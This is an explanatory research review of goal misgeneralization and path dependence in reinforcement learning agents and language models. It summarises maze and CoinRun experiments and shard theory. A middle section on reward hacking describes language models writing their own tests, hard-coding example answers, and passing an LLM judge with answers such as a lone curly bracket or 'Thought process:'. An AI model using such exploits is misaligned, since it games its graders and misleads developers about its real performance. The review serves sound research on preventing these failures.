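Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on video games with randomly generated levels, so the agents had to learn general skills instead of memorizing a route. In CoinRun, the coin was always next to the right-hand wall during training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

These agents might have learned either to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 attempts in which the agent reached the wall, it went through. But the agent's critic assigned its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and these values hardly depended on whether a coin was there. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, so describing an agent as having a single proxy goal can be misleading.

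Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this habit, and larger shares reduced it further. Agents that had never seen a randomly placed coin still missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see coins would have, so the coin seems to have influenced them somewhat.

The researchers also varied the cheese's position during training, placing it within a region around the top right corner of the maze instead of always in the corner itself. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

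Two other mazes produced different kinds of proxy. In one, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. In the other maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, they went for the gem in 89% of 102 attempts. Brown and Young's maze agents relied more on shape than on colour, so this preference doesn't hold for maze agents in general.

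Langosco and colleagues saw these habits across several seeds, but a few seeds can't rule out less common outcomes. If one run in ten learned a different proxy, there would be a 59% chance that none of five runs did.

### Retraining the same agent hundreds of times

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed up the yellow-line experiment with more than 1,000 agents. The original game shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half of the time and gems about a fifth of the time, so the preference for the gem might have had little to do with colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek first redrew both objects in pure colours to keep them visible and fixed the maze size at 5 by 5 squares. These changes also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a GPU to 40 minutes.

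They trained agents in groups of 100. Agents within a group differed only in their seed, which determined their initial weights and training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. This difference let them distinguish agents with an unusual preference from agents that were lost. Because an agent sometimes steps on one object on its way to the other, they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

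Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents chose it over the gem, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents still navigated competently.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow has full red and green but no blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. If it relies on red, it can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes for the gem. If it relies on green, it can detect both objects, and the line also has the familiar shape. The apparent preference for shape over colour may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

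Red and green lines may have given such different results because the background textures in the first mazes were not balanced across the three colour channels. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two colours were much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly between the red line and the green line, though many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. Across agents, the choice between red and green accounted for 56% of the variation in the choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), so the channel explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

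To look for rarer outcomes, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three channels, and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. The researchers found it by searching a large set of results for anything unusual, but each test used 1,000 mazes, so the preference was almost certainly real. With a single case, the true rate of such agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If it were 1 in 512, a developer who trained five agents would have only a 1% chance of getting one.

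### Features that always occur together

These experiments didn't test whether exploration influenced which proxy the agent learned. Whether it could have depends on whether the correlates of reward ever occur separately during training and, if they do, which of them earn reward. The following analysis is original to this report.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner of every training maze. A mouse that heads for the corner takes the same steps as one that heads for the cheese, so it gets the same rewards and data. Preferring the corner can't produce more evidence for it, so exploration can't amplify the preference. The choice of proxy must come from the features the network learns.

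CoinRun with a fixed coin works this way, as do the maze with the cheese always in the corner and all the mazes with a coloured line. The maze with keys and chests comes close, because an agent that is always short of keys benefits from collecting every one. The preferences that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found did change with the seed, but they aren't evidence of exploration lock-in, because a supervised classifier could settle on a colour channel just as arbitrarily.

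Early experience might still have affected which features the networks learned. If the line stood out in the green channel in the first few mazes, a network might learn to use green. Once it reached the line reliably, it would have little training signal left from which to learn to use red. But the initial weights could also have determined this, and changing the seed changed both the weights and the mazes. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a network on every combination of ten sets of initial weights and ten sequences of mazes. At 40 minutes per run, the 100 runs would take about 67 GPU hours.

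The results also fit the idea that chance matters most when two features are about equally easy to learn. Agents split evenly between red and green on black backgrounds, where the two color channels were most alike. On textured backgrounds, most agents apparently relied on green. In the corner maze, agents consistently relied on location rather than the cheese.

### Different behaviours that both earn reward

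Now suppose the corner and the cheese are in different places, each gives a reward of 1, and reaching either ends the attempt. The mouse's preference then affects the data it learns from, so an early preference for the corner can grow until the mouse stops visiting the cheese. Similarly, in language models, some strategies displaced others that earned the same reward. None of the maze agents above trained with the corner and cheese set up this way.

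The proxy goal a language model learns changes from one training run to the next if its grader has a flaw, because a correct answer and a trick that fools the grader can earn the same reward. Researchers call using such tricks reward hacking. It differs from goal misgeneralization because the reward itself is faulty.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs in which models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems through GRPO. In most runs, the exploit was for a model to earn full reward by writing its own tests for its program. In the others, it was to write a program that worked only on the examples given in the problem. The runs covered 33 recipes, which varied the order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of rollouts and other settings. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts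 were exploits.

Models that used the exploit more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner, and onset also varied between repeats of the same recipe. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more runs of the same recipe, the prediction was off by 24% on average. The repeats started from the same model and trained on the problems in the same order, so the variation probably came mostly from the answers the model happened to sample.

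SimHack is a simulator based on this process. It ignores the network's weights and tracks only the probability that the model will solve each problem, exploit it or do neither:

1. The starting probabilities come from the model's answers before reinforcement learning.
2. At each step, the simulator draws rollouts at random from the current probabilities, for the problems that the recipe specifies.
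3. It scores each rollout against the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the probabilities for all problems, including those that weren't in the batch, because an exploit that earns reward on one problem can spread to others.

If Δ is the change in the log-odds of each behaviour since the start of training, the basic update is

Δ_new = Δ + η(A ⊙ Δ + b)

where η is the learning rate and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A and b depend on the sampled rollouts. A strengthens or weakens changes that are already under way, while b adds new ones. The full version also smooths the updates over time.

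The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onset for eight recipes on the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, about half the error of estimates from five real runs. The comparison favors SimHack because it used 100 simulated runs per recipe, while the median of five real runs is noisy. Both methods had zero error for one recipe, probably because its runs typically never reached onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs. SimHack was only slightly better than five real runs at predicting how soon the earliest fifth of runs would reach onset.

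The order of the problems also affected onset. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to select four orderings, and in real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four simpler orderings. This is path dependence, but it results from a deliberate choice of order rather than chance. Each set of problems had only one kind of flaw, so the experiments show that chance affects when an exploit takes over, but they can't show whether it affects which exploit does.

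### Why more rollouts can speed up exploits but reduce drift

Onset tended to come earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem. In toy experiments by Li and colleagues, larger groups of rollouts generally kept equally rewarded strategies closer together. The two results are compatible because a larger group brings each update closer to the average update.

When two strategies start out equally common and are equally rewarded, only sampling noise makes one become more common than the other, and larger groups of rollouts reduce that noise. If each strategy has a probability of 50%, its share of a group typically varies by 12.5 percentage points with 16 rollouts and by about 6 with 64.

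An exploit usually starts out rare. On a problem the model mostly fails, the average update makes the exploit more likely because it gets more reward than a typical attempt, but the model has to sample it first. If exploits make up 0.5% of answers, a group of 16 answers will contain at least one about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 27% of the time.

GRPO adds to the effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation, which gives a lone success an advantage of 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. If all other answers fail, the average push towards the exploit per rollout is almost twice as large in the bigger group. But a step with 64 rollouts per problem uses four times as much data as one with 16, so an exploit that takes over in fewer steps may not need fewer rollouts in total.

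### Which exploit takes hold

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied several exploits at once. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of an opening curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never produced these answers by itself, so the researchers first trained it to give 14 types of them occasionally. They predicted that the first exploit to take hold would be the one with the highest exposure:

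exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting model's answers that use the exploit, and f is how often the judge accepts it.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one with the highest acceptance rate from the judge. All 12 runs used problems that the model rarely solved. Few other answers earn reward on such problems, so an accepted exploit gets about 2.6 times the advantage it gets on easy problems.

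The first exploit differed between runs with different seeds, but the researchers had deliberately given each seed a different mix of exploits. Chance therefore seems to have had little influence on which exploit came first, though it might matter more when two exploits have nearly the same exposure.

The first exploit did not always last. In four further runs, the model started with two exploits, and the judge accepted the one with lower exposure more often. The lower-exposure exploit later replaced the first in three runs. In the fourth, the model had stopped producing it, so the first exploit stayed, which looks like exploration lock-in.

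One of the three runs that switched differed from the run that didn't only in its seed, so changing the seed was enough to change the exploit the model ended up with. However, this is a single pair of runs, and the seed also affected the training before reinforcement learning, so the two models may have started with somewhat different tendencies.

### When only the intended goal earns reward

Suppose instead that only the cheese earns reward, and that in some mazes it lies away from the corner. Those mazes show which goal the mouse is pursuing. A mouse that goes to the corner in them gets no reward, so training should correct the proxy, provided that the mouse sometimes finds the cheese.

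If the cheese is away from the corner in 5% of levels, and the mouse stumbles on it in 2% of those levels, then it finds cheese away from the corner in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of its attempts, or one in 1,000. It earns reward at the corner in about 950 in 1,000. If its habit of going to the corner strengthens until it finds the cheese in only 0.2% of those levels, such finds fall to one in 10,000 attempts. If the algorithm uses a baseline, failed attempts in those levels still make the mouse less likely to go to the corner there, but it doesn't learn from them where to go instead.

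In CoinRun, placing 2% of the coins randomly may have been enough to correct the agent's goal because an agent running right will often hit a misplaced coin by accident. In a maze, the route to the corner may not pass the cheese. If the cheese is always somewhere near the corner, heading for the corner first reduces the agent's reward only slightly, so the correction is weak. That may be why agents kept using location as a cue until the cheese could appear anywhere in a large region.

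An agent can also remove from its own data the situations that would distinguish a proxy from the intended goal. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built a maze with two goals, where a green or purple signal at the start shows which goal earns a reward and which a penalty. At first the agent has to remember the signal. Once it always takes one route after green and another after purple, it can choose the goal from its location alone. Location is a reliable cue only because of the agent's own habits. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, and contrast it with the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, who built the misleading correlation into the training levels.

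A test for the habit added ice to the maze, which pushed the agent off its usual route. PPO agents got better at the icy maze at first, then worse as they settled into fixed routes. DQN agents with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps kept doing well. Those with a buffer of only 10,000 steps, which soon held little but the same few routes, also got worse unless they kept taking random actions 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also solved the problem in this maze, but random noise wasn't enough in another.

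In these experiments, the feedback loop between the agents' behaviour and their training data created a proxy goal that the maze didn't impose. The proxy came from narrow data late in training, not from an unlucky start. Keeping old, varied experience protected the agents, whereas in primacy bias, heavy training on early experience harms the agent.

### Training on levels where the proxy fails

A designer who knows the proxy can add more telling levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find them without knowing the proxy. They define the regret of a policy π in a level θ as

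regret(π, θ) = best possible return in θ − return of π in θ

Ordinary training optimizes for average return. If 1% of mazes are telling, a mouse that always goes to the corner still earns 99% of the maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if telling levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues only the proxy can come as close to the best average return as training can be expected to get.

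Minimax regret training uses an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent on them. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret in telling levels and none in the others, so the adversary chooses telling levels until the mouse learns to seek the cheese. The researchers prove that if a policy comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels. The method works only if the adversary can produce telling levels and the reward in them is correct.

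The researchers tested two practical versions in three grid worlds. One stores the levels with the highest regret and trains on them repeatedly, while the other also edits stored levels to make similar ones. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were telling in two of the worlds, a corner maze and a maze with keys and chests. In the third, where a dish normally marked the cheese, 1% was enough to stop them from pursuing the proxy. In the corner maze, both regret-based methods worked with 1% telling levels, and some versions worked with fewer. When training included no telling levels, a method could succeed only if it could create them through editing.

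Both methods also need an estimate of the best possible return, which designers usually don't know. In practice, they use the highest return the agent has achieved in that level, so the estimate again depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the mouse has never found the cheese in a certain maze, its best and current returns there are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by keeping the maze. After one lucky success, the estimate rises and the mouse will practise in that maze repeatedly, whereas in ordinary training it might never see the maze again.

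In the world with keys and chests, the agent rarely got high returns in telling levels by chance. The editing method did worse than ordinary training when it relied on the agent's best past return. When the researchers supplied the true best return instead, the agent learned the intended goal even when telling levels were very rare.

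## Does the first goal an agent learns affect the goals it learns later?

An agent's first goal can affect both what it pursues later and how it learns its next goal. Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach one kind of object and then another. The agents kept much of their preference for the first object, and what they already valued limited what they came to value next. This shows that an agent's history matters, but because Brown and Young chose the order of the goals, their experiment doesn't test whether a chance preference can grow by changing the data the agent collects.

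### One goal, then another

The agents moved through randomly generated mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each maze contained a goal object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that did not reach it. An attempt ended after 200 steps.

Brown and Young used PPO to train 12 agents, one for each combination of colour and shape, for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained another 190 agents to study the effect of adding a distractor (an object that doesn't affect the reward), for a total of 298.

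In the test mazes, the agents had a choice of two objects. Adding green and two new shapes made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent attempted each pair 100 times, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

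P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs using the Elo method for rating chess players. They correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent's choices across all 276 pairs can therefore mostly be predicted from 24 scores, one per object. Averaging the scores of all red objects, for example, shows how much an agent values red.

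Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on red crosses went for crosses much more than for red objects, but the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red and only weakly preferred diamonds.

### Old values persist and hold back new ones

An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal likewise scored much higher than they did in matched agents whose first goal had a different feature instead. However, the second stage did little to remove these preferences. Blue diamonds no longer appeared in the mazes, so agents that preferred them didn't reduce their reward by doing so.

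When two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more. But it valued the cross shape far less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

Agents whose two goals had nothing in common came to value the new features much more than agents whose goals shared a feature, though both had trained for equally long. Competition with the shared feature explains this difference better than a general loss of plasticity, which could also make a network slow to value something new. Brown and Young, however, consider their results consistent with both mechanisms.

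Reversing the order of the goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature. Crosses, for example, often scored much lower when they came second. If the goals shared no feature, the order made little difference.

Brown and Young ran each sequence of goals with only one random seed. They argue that the many similar sequences partly make up for this. But the 96 two-stage agents are copies of only 12 first-stage agents, so a chance quirk in one of them would have passed to all eight of its copies. Without repeated runs, the effect of order also cannot be compared with the variation between seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

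The first stage also took up half of each agent's training, long enough to learn the first goal well. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a few lucky attempts at the start could have a similar effect. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might weaken early values.

### A model in which values add up

Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them:

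1. An object's value is v = φ · Sw. Here φ records which colour and shape the object has. The matrix S sets how strongly each feature responds to training and how much training on one feature affects the others.
2. In a maze with one object, the agent reaches the object with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).
3. Training changes w by gradient ascent to increase J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is the entropy, which is highest when p is 0.5, so the term τh(p) keeps p from reaching 1.
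4. If there is a second goal, the model repeats the process with that goal, starting from the w that the first stage produced.

The gradient is

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

The factor p(1 − p) also appeared in the one-step game and the two-armed bandit. The factor 1 − τv is zero when the object's total value v reaches 1/τ, so learning stops at that point, regardless of which feature supplies the value.

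Suppose that τ = 1, all values start at zero, and S has no effect, so an object's value is its colour's value plus its shape's value. Training on red diamonds must raise their total value from 0 to 1, so red and diamond gain 0.5 each. If the goal then changes to red crosses, their total value starts at 0.5 because of red, so red and cross gain only 0.25 each.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
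|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamonds, then red crosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This small example reproduces all the main effects. The diamond keeps its value through the second stage, the shared colour becomes more valuable, and the cross is worth half as much if it comes second. In the last row, where the goals have nothing in common, the cross gets its full value.

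The order matters even more with the settings that Brown and Young fitted to their real agents. With those settings, their formula predicts a value of about 1.6 for the cross shape after training on red crosses alone. If red diamonds are the other goal, the predicted value is 1.3 when red crosses came first and 0.3 when they came second. Across all agents and objects, the model's values accounted for about 68% of the variation in the measured scores.

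### The link to conditioning

The model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner theory of conditioning, in which an animal learns about a cue only to the extent that the reward is still unexpected:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the cue's association with the reward, and ΔV is the change in V in one trial. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, λ is the maximum strength the reward can support, and α and β set the speed of learning.

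Blocking is complete when the first cue already predicts the reward perfectly, because ΣV then equals λ and there is no error left to learn from. If the first cue has reached only half of λ, a second cue can still gain part of the rest. In the maze model, 1 − τv corresponds to λ − ΣV. Training on red diamonds gave the color red half of the target value, so red only partly blocked learning about the cross.

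The agents' learning curves fit this account. Performance often dropped when the goal changed, then quickly recovered. In some runs it didn't drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. Such an agent succeeds from the start of the second stage, so it makes few errors from which to learn about the other feature.

### How much of this is due to order?

Brown and Young compared their model with two simpler versions. One included every goal but ignored their order, and the other included only the last goal. They measured how far the predictions were from the agents' real choices (the KL divergence, where lower is better):

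| Model | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last goal only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

(For the last column, the researchers fitted the models only to agents with one stage of training.)

Leaving out the first goal made the predictions much worse, while ignoring the order made them only slightly worse. Order accounts for about 4% of the full model's improvement over the version with only the last goal across all agents, and 21% among two-stage agents. These averages include many agents for which order should hardly matter. In the main analysis, only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents had goals that shared exactly one feature.

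The persistence of old values is therefore weak evidence of path dependence in the sense that order matters, because a model can predict that an agent will value both of its goals without information about which came first. The difference between agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders is clearer evidence.

These effects didn't require a feedback loop between behaviour and data. The researchers decided which object earned a reward, and an agent that preferred diamonds didn't come across more of them. To test whether such a loop amplifies preferences, they could train agents that differ only in their random seeds, put two equally rewarded objects in every training maze, and see whether small early preferences grow.

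### High and low path dependence

Researchers disagree about how much early training matters for neural networks in general. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes. With high path dependence, small differences early in training lead to different final models. What the network learns early survives, so testing it halfway through training reveals a lot about the finished model. With low path dependence, different runs produce similar models, and later learning often replaces what the network learned first.

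Hebbar and Hubinger suggest mechanisms by which early features could persist or be replaced, but take no firm position on which is more common. Early features may remove the training signal for alternatives, as red did for the cross. A better solution may also appear late and replace the early features, as can happen in grokking.

They also distinguish consistency over time from consistency between runs. If an agent learns the wrong proxy in half of its runs, consistency over time would let researchers pause a run early and tell which proxy the agent will end up with. Brown and Young's results suggest that values can be consistent over time, even through a change of goal. But they used only one seed per sequence, so their results can't show how consistent the runs are with each other.

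One reader of the post pointed out, as evidence against high path dependence, that language models of many sizes develop induction heads, circuits that help them continue repeated patterns, at around the same point in training. Another cited transfer learning research as evidence for high path dependence. A third argued that the answer probably differs between training processes. The maze results support this last view, since even within one experiment the effect of learning order depended on whether the goals shared a feature.

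### Shard theory

Shard theory gives early rewards a larger role. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 to explain how people form values, and its supporters also apply it to artificial agents. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and over time the person comes to value friendship.

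Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, describes how this could become self-reinforcing:

1. A baby gets a lollipop by chance, and the reward strengthens whatever computations were active just before.
2. When the baby next sees a lollipop, those computations become active again and make it reach out.
3. This leads to more lollipops, which strengthen the same computations further.
4. An older child or adult can also plan around future rewards. Someone may avoid heroin because they expect its rewards to change what they care about.

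The first step fits the maze results fairly well. Udell expects agents to pick up many proxies for reward, and Brown and Young's agents often valued both colours and shapes, including some from an earlier goal. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope described work by Turner's group on the agent that had learned to go to the top right corner. It went to the cheese when cheese was nearby and to the corner otherwise. This suggests that two influences guided the agent, depending on the situation, even though it had trained on only one task.

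Steps 2 and 3 describe the loop between behaviour and data, which Brown and Young didn't test. The language models that converged on one of several rewarded strategies are better evidence for it. Step 4 needs an agent that can foresee how training will change it, and nothing in the maze experiments suggests that those agents could. Udell also acknowledges that shard theory will probably turn out to be wrong, and that it doesn't explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older.

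Shard theory doesn't require the outcome to depend on luck. Pope, one of its leading supporters, wrote in an addendum to the interview that deep learning "just isn't that delicate / order dependent". As evidence, he cited a study in which image classifiers with different designs learned images in a similar order. He also argued in the interview that blind and sighted people have much the same moral values despite having very different experiences.

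The classifier study is weaker evidence than it may seem. If every network learns A before B, we can't tell what would have happened if B had come first. Brown and Young deliberately changed the order, and the result changed for goals that shared a feature. Unlike agents, classifiers also don't choose their own data, so a stable learning order in classifiers doesn't show that agents will have similar experiences.

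### Networks that stay near their starting point

Some critics argue that the order of training examples should matter little in large networks. In their view, these networks train in the lazy regime, where the weights and features barely change, so an example should have much the same effect whenever it appears.

Order can still matter when the features are fixed. In Brown and Young's model, an object's value is a linear function of w with fixed features, yet the cross ends up with 0.5 or 0.25 depending on the order. The direction of an update stays the same, but its size depends on how much error remains after earlier training.

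The critics' argument is stronger if training keeps returning to both goals. In the same worked example, if training alternates between red diamonds and red crosses, the values settle at about 0.67 for red and 0.33 for each shape, whichever goal came first. A replay buffer that still contains the early experience could have a similar effect. An on-policy agent whose surroundings have changed can't keep returning to both goals, and neither can an agent that has stopped visiting one of its options. So in a nearly linear network, exploration lock-in could preserve an order effect that more varied data would remove.

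If training stays near its starting point, the starting point matters more. A language model's starting point is whatever pretraining produced. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists a related possibility, that a model's final goals depend on which goals pretraining made more likely. Both ideas give early training an important role, but neither depends on chance. Two reinforcement learning runs that begin from the same pretrained model start with the same tendencies.

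### Can selection for reward erase early differences?

Another objection is that training selects for whatever earns the most reward. If an early preference reduces reward, training should weaken it, and runs that began differently should become more alike.

Brown and Young's model shows when this should happen. Suppose an agent has trained on blue diamonds, so that blue and diamond are worth 0.5 each, and its new goal is a red cross. If the mazes contain only red crosses, the old values stay at 0.5. If every maze also contains a blue diamond as a distractor, the gradient also lowers the distractor's value in proportion to how often the agent would choose it. In the model, the agent initially chooses the blue diamond 58% of the time, and a single update with a step size of 1 cuts the values of blue and diamond from 0.5 to about 0.22.

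Selection can therefore remove an old preference quickly, but only if it reduces the agent's reward in situations the agent encounters. A similar limit applied to the language models that Lyu and colleagues trained. Once a model had stopped producing a more successful exploit, that exploit couldn't replace the first one.

Selection also can't distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour in training, so more training of the same kind can't correct the goal of the mouse whose cheese is always in the corner. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* defends predicting an AI's motives from the behaviour that training selects, but stresses that models with almost identical behaviour in training can act very differently later. It adds that this approach leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.
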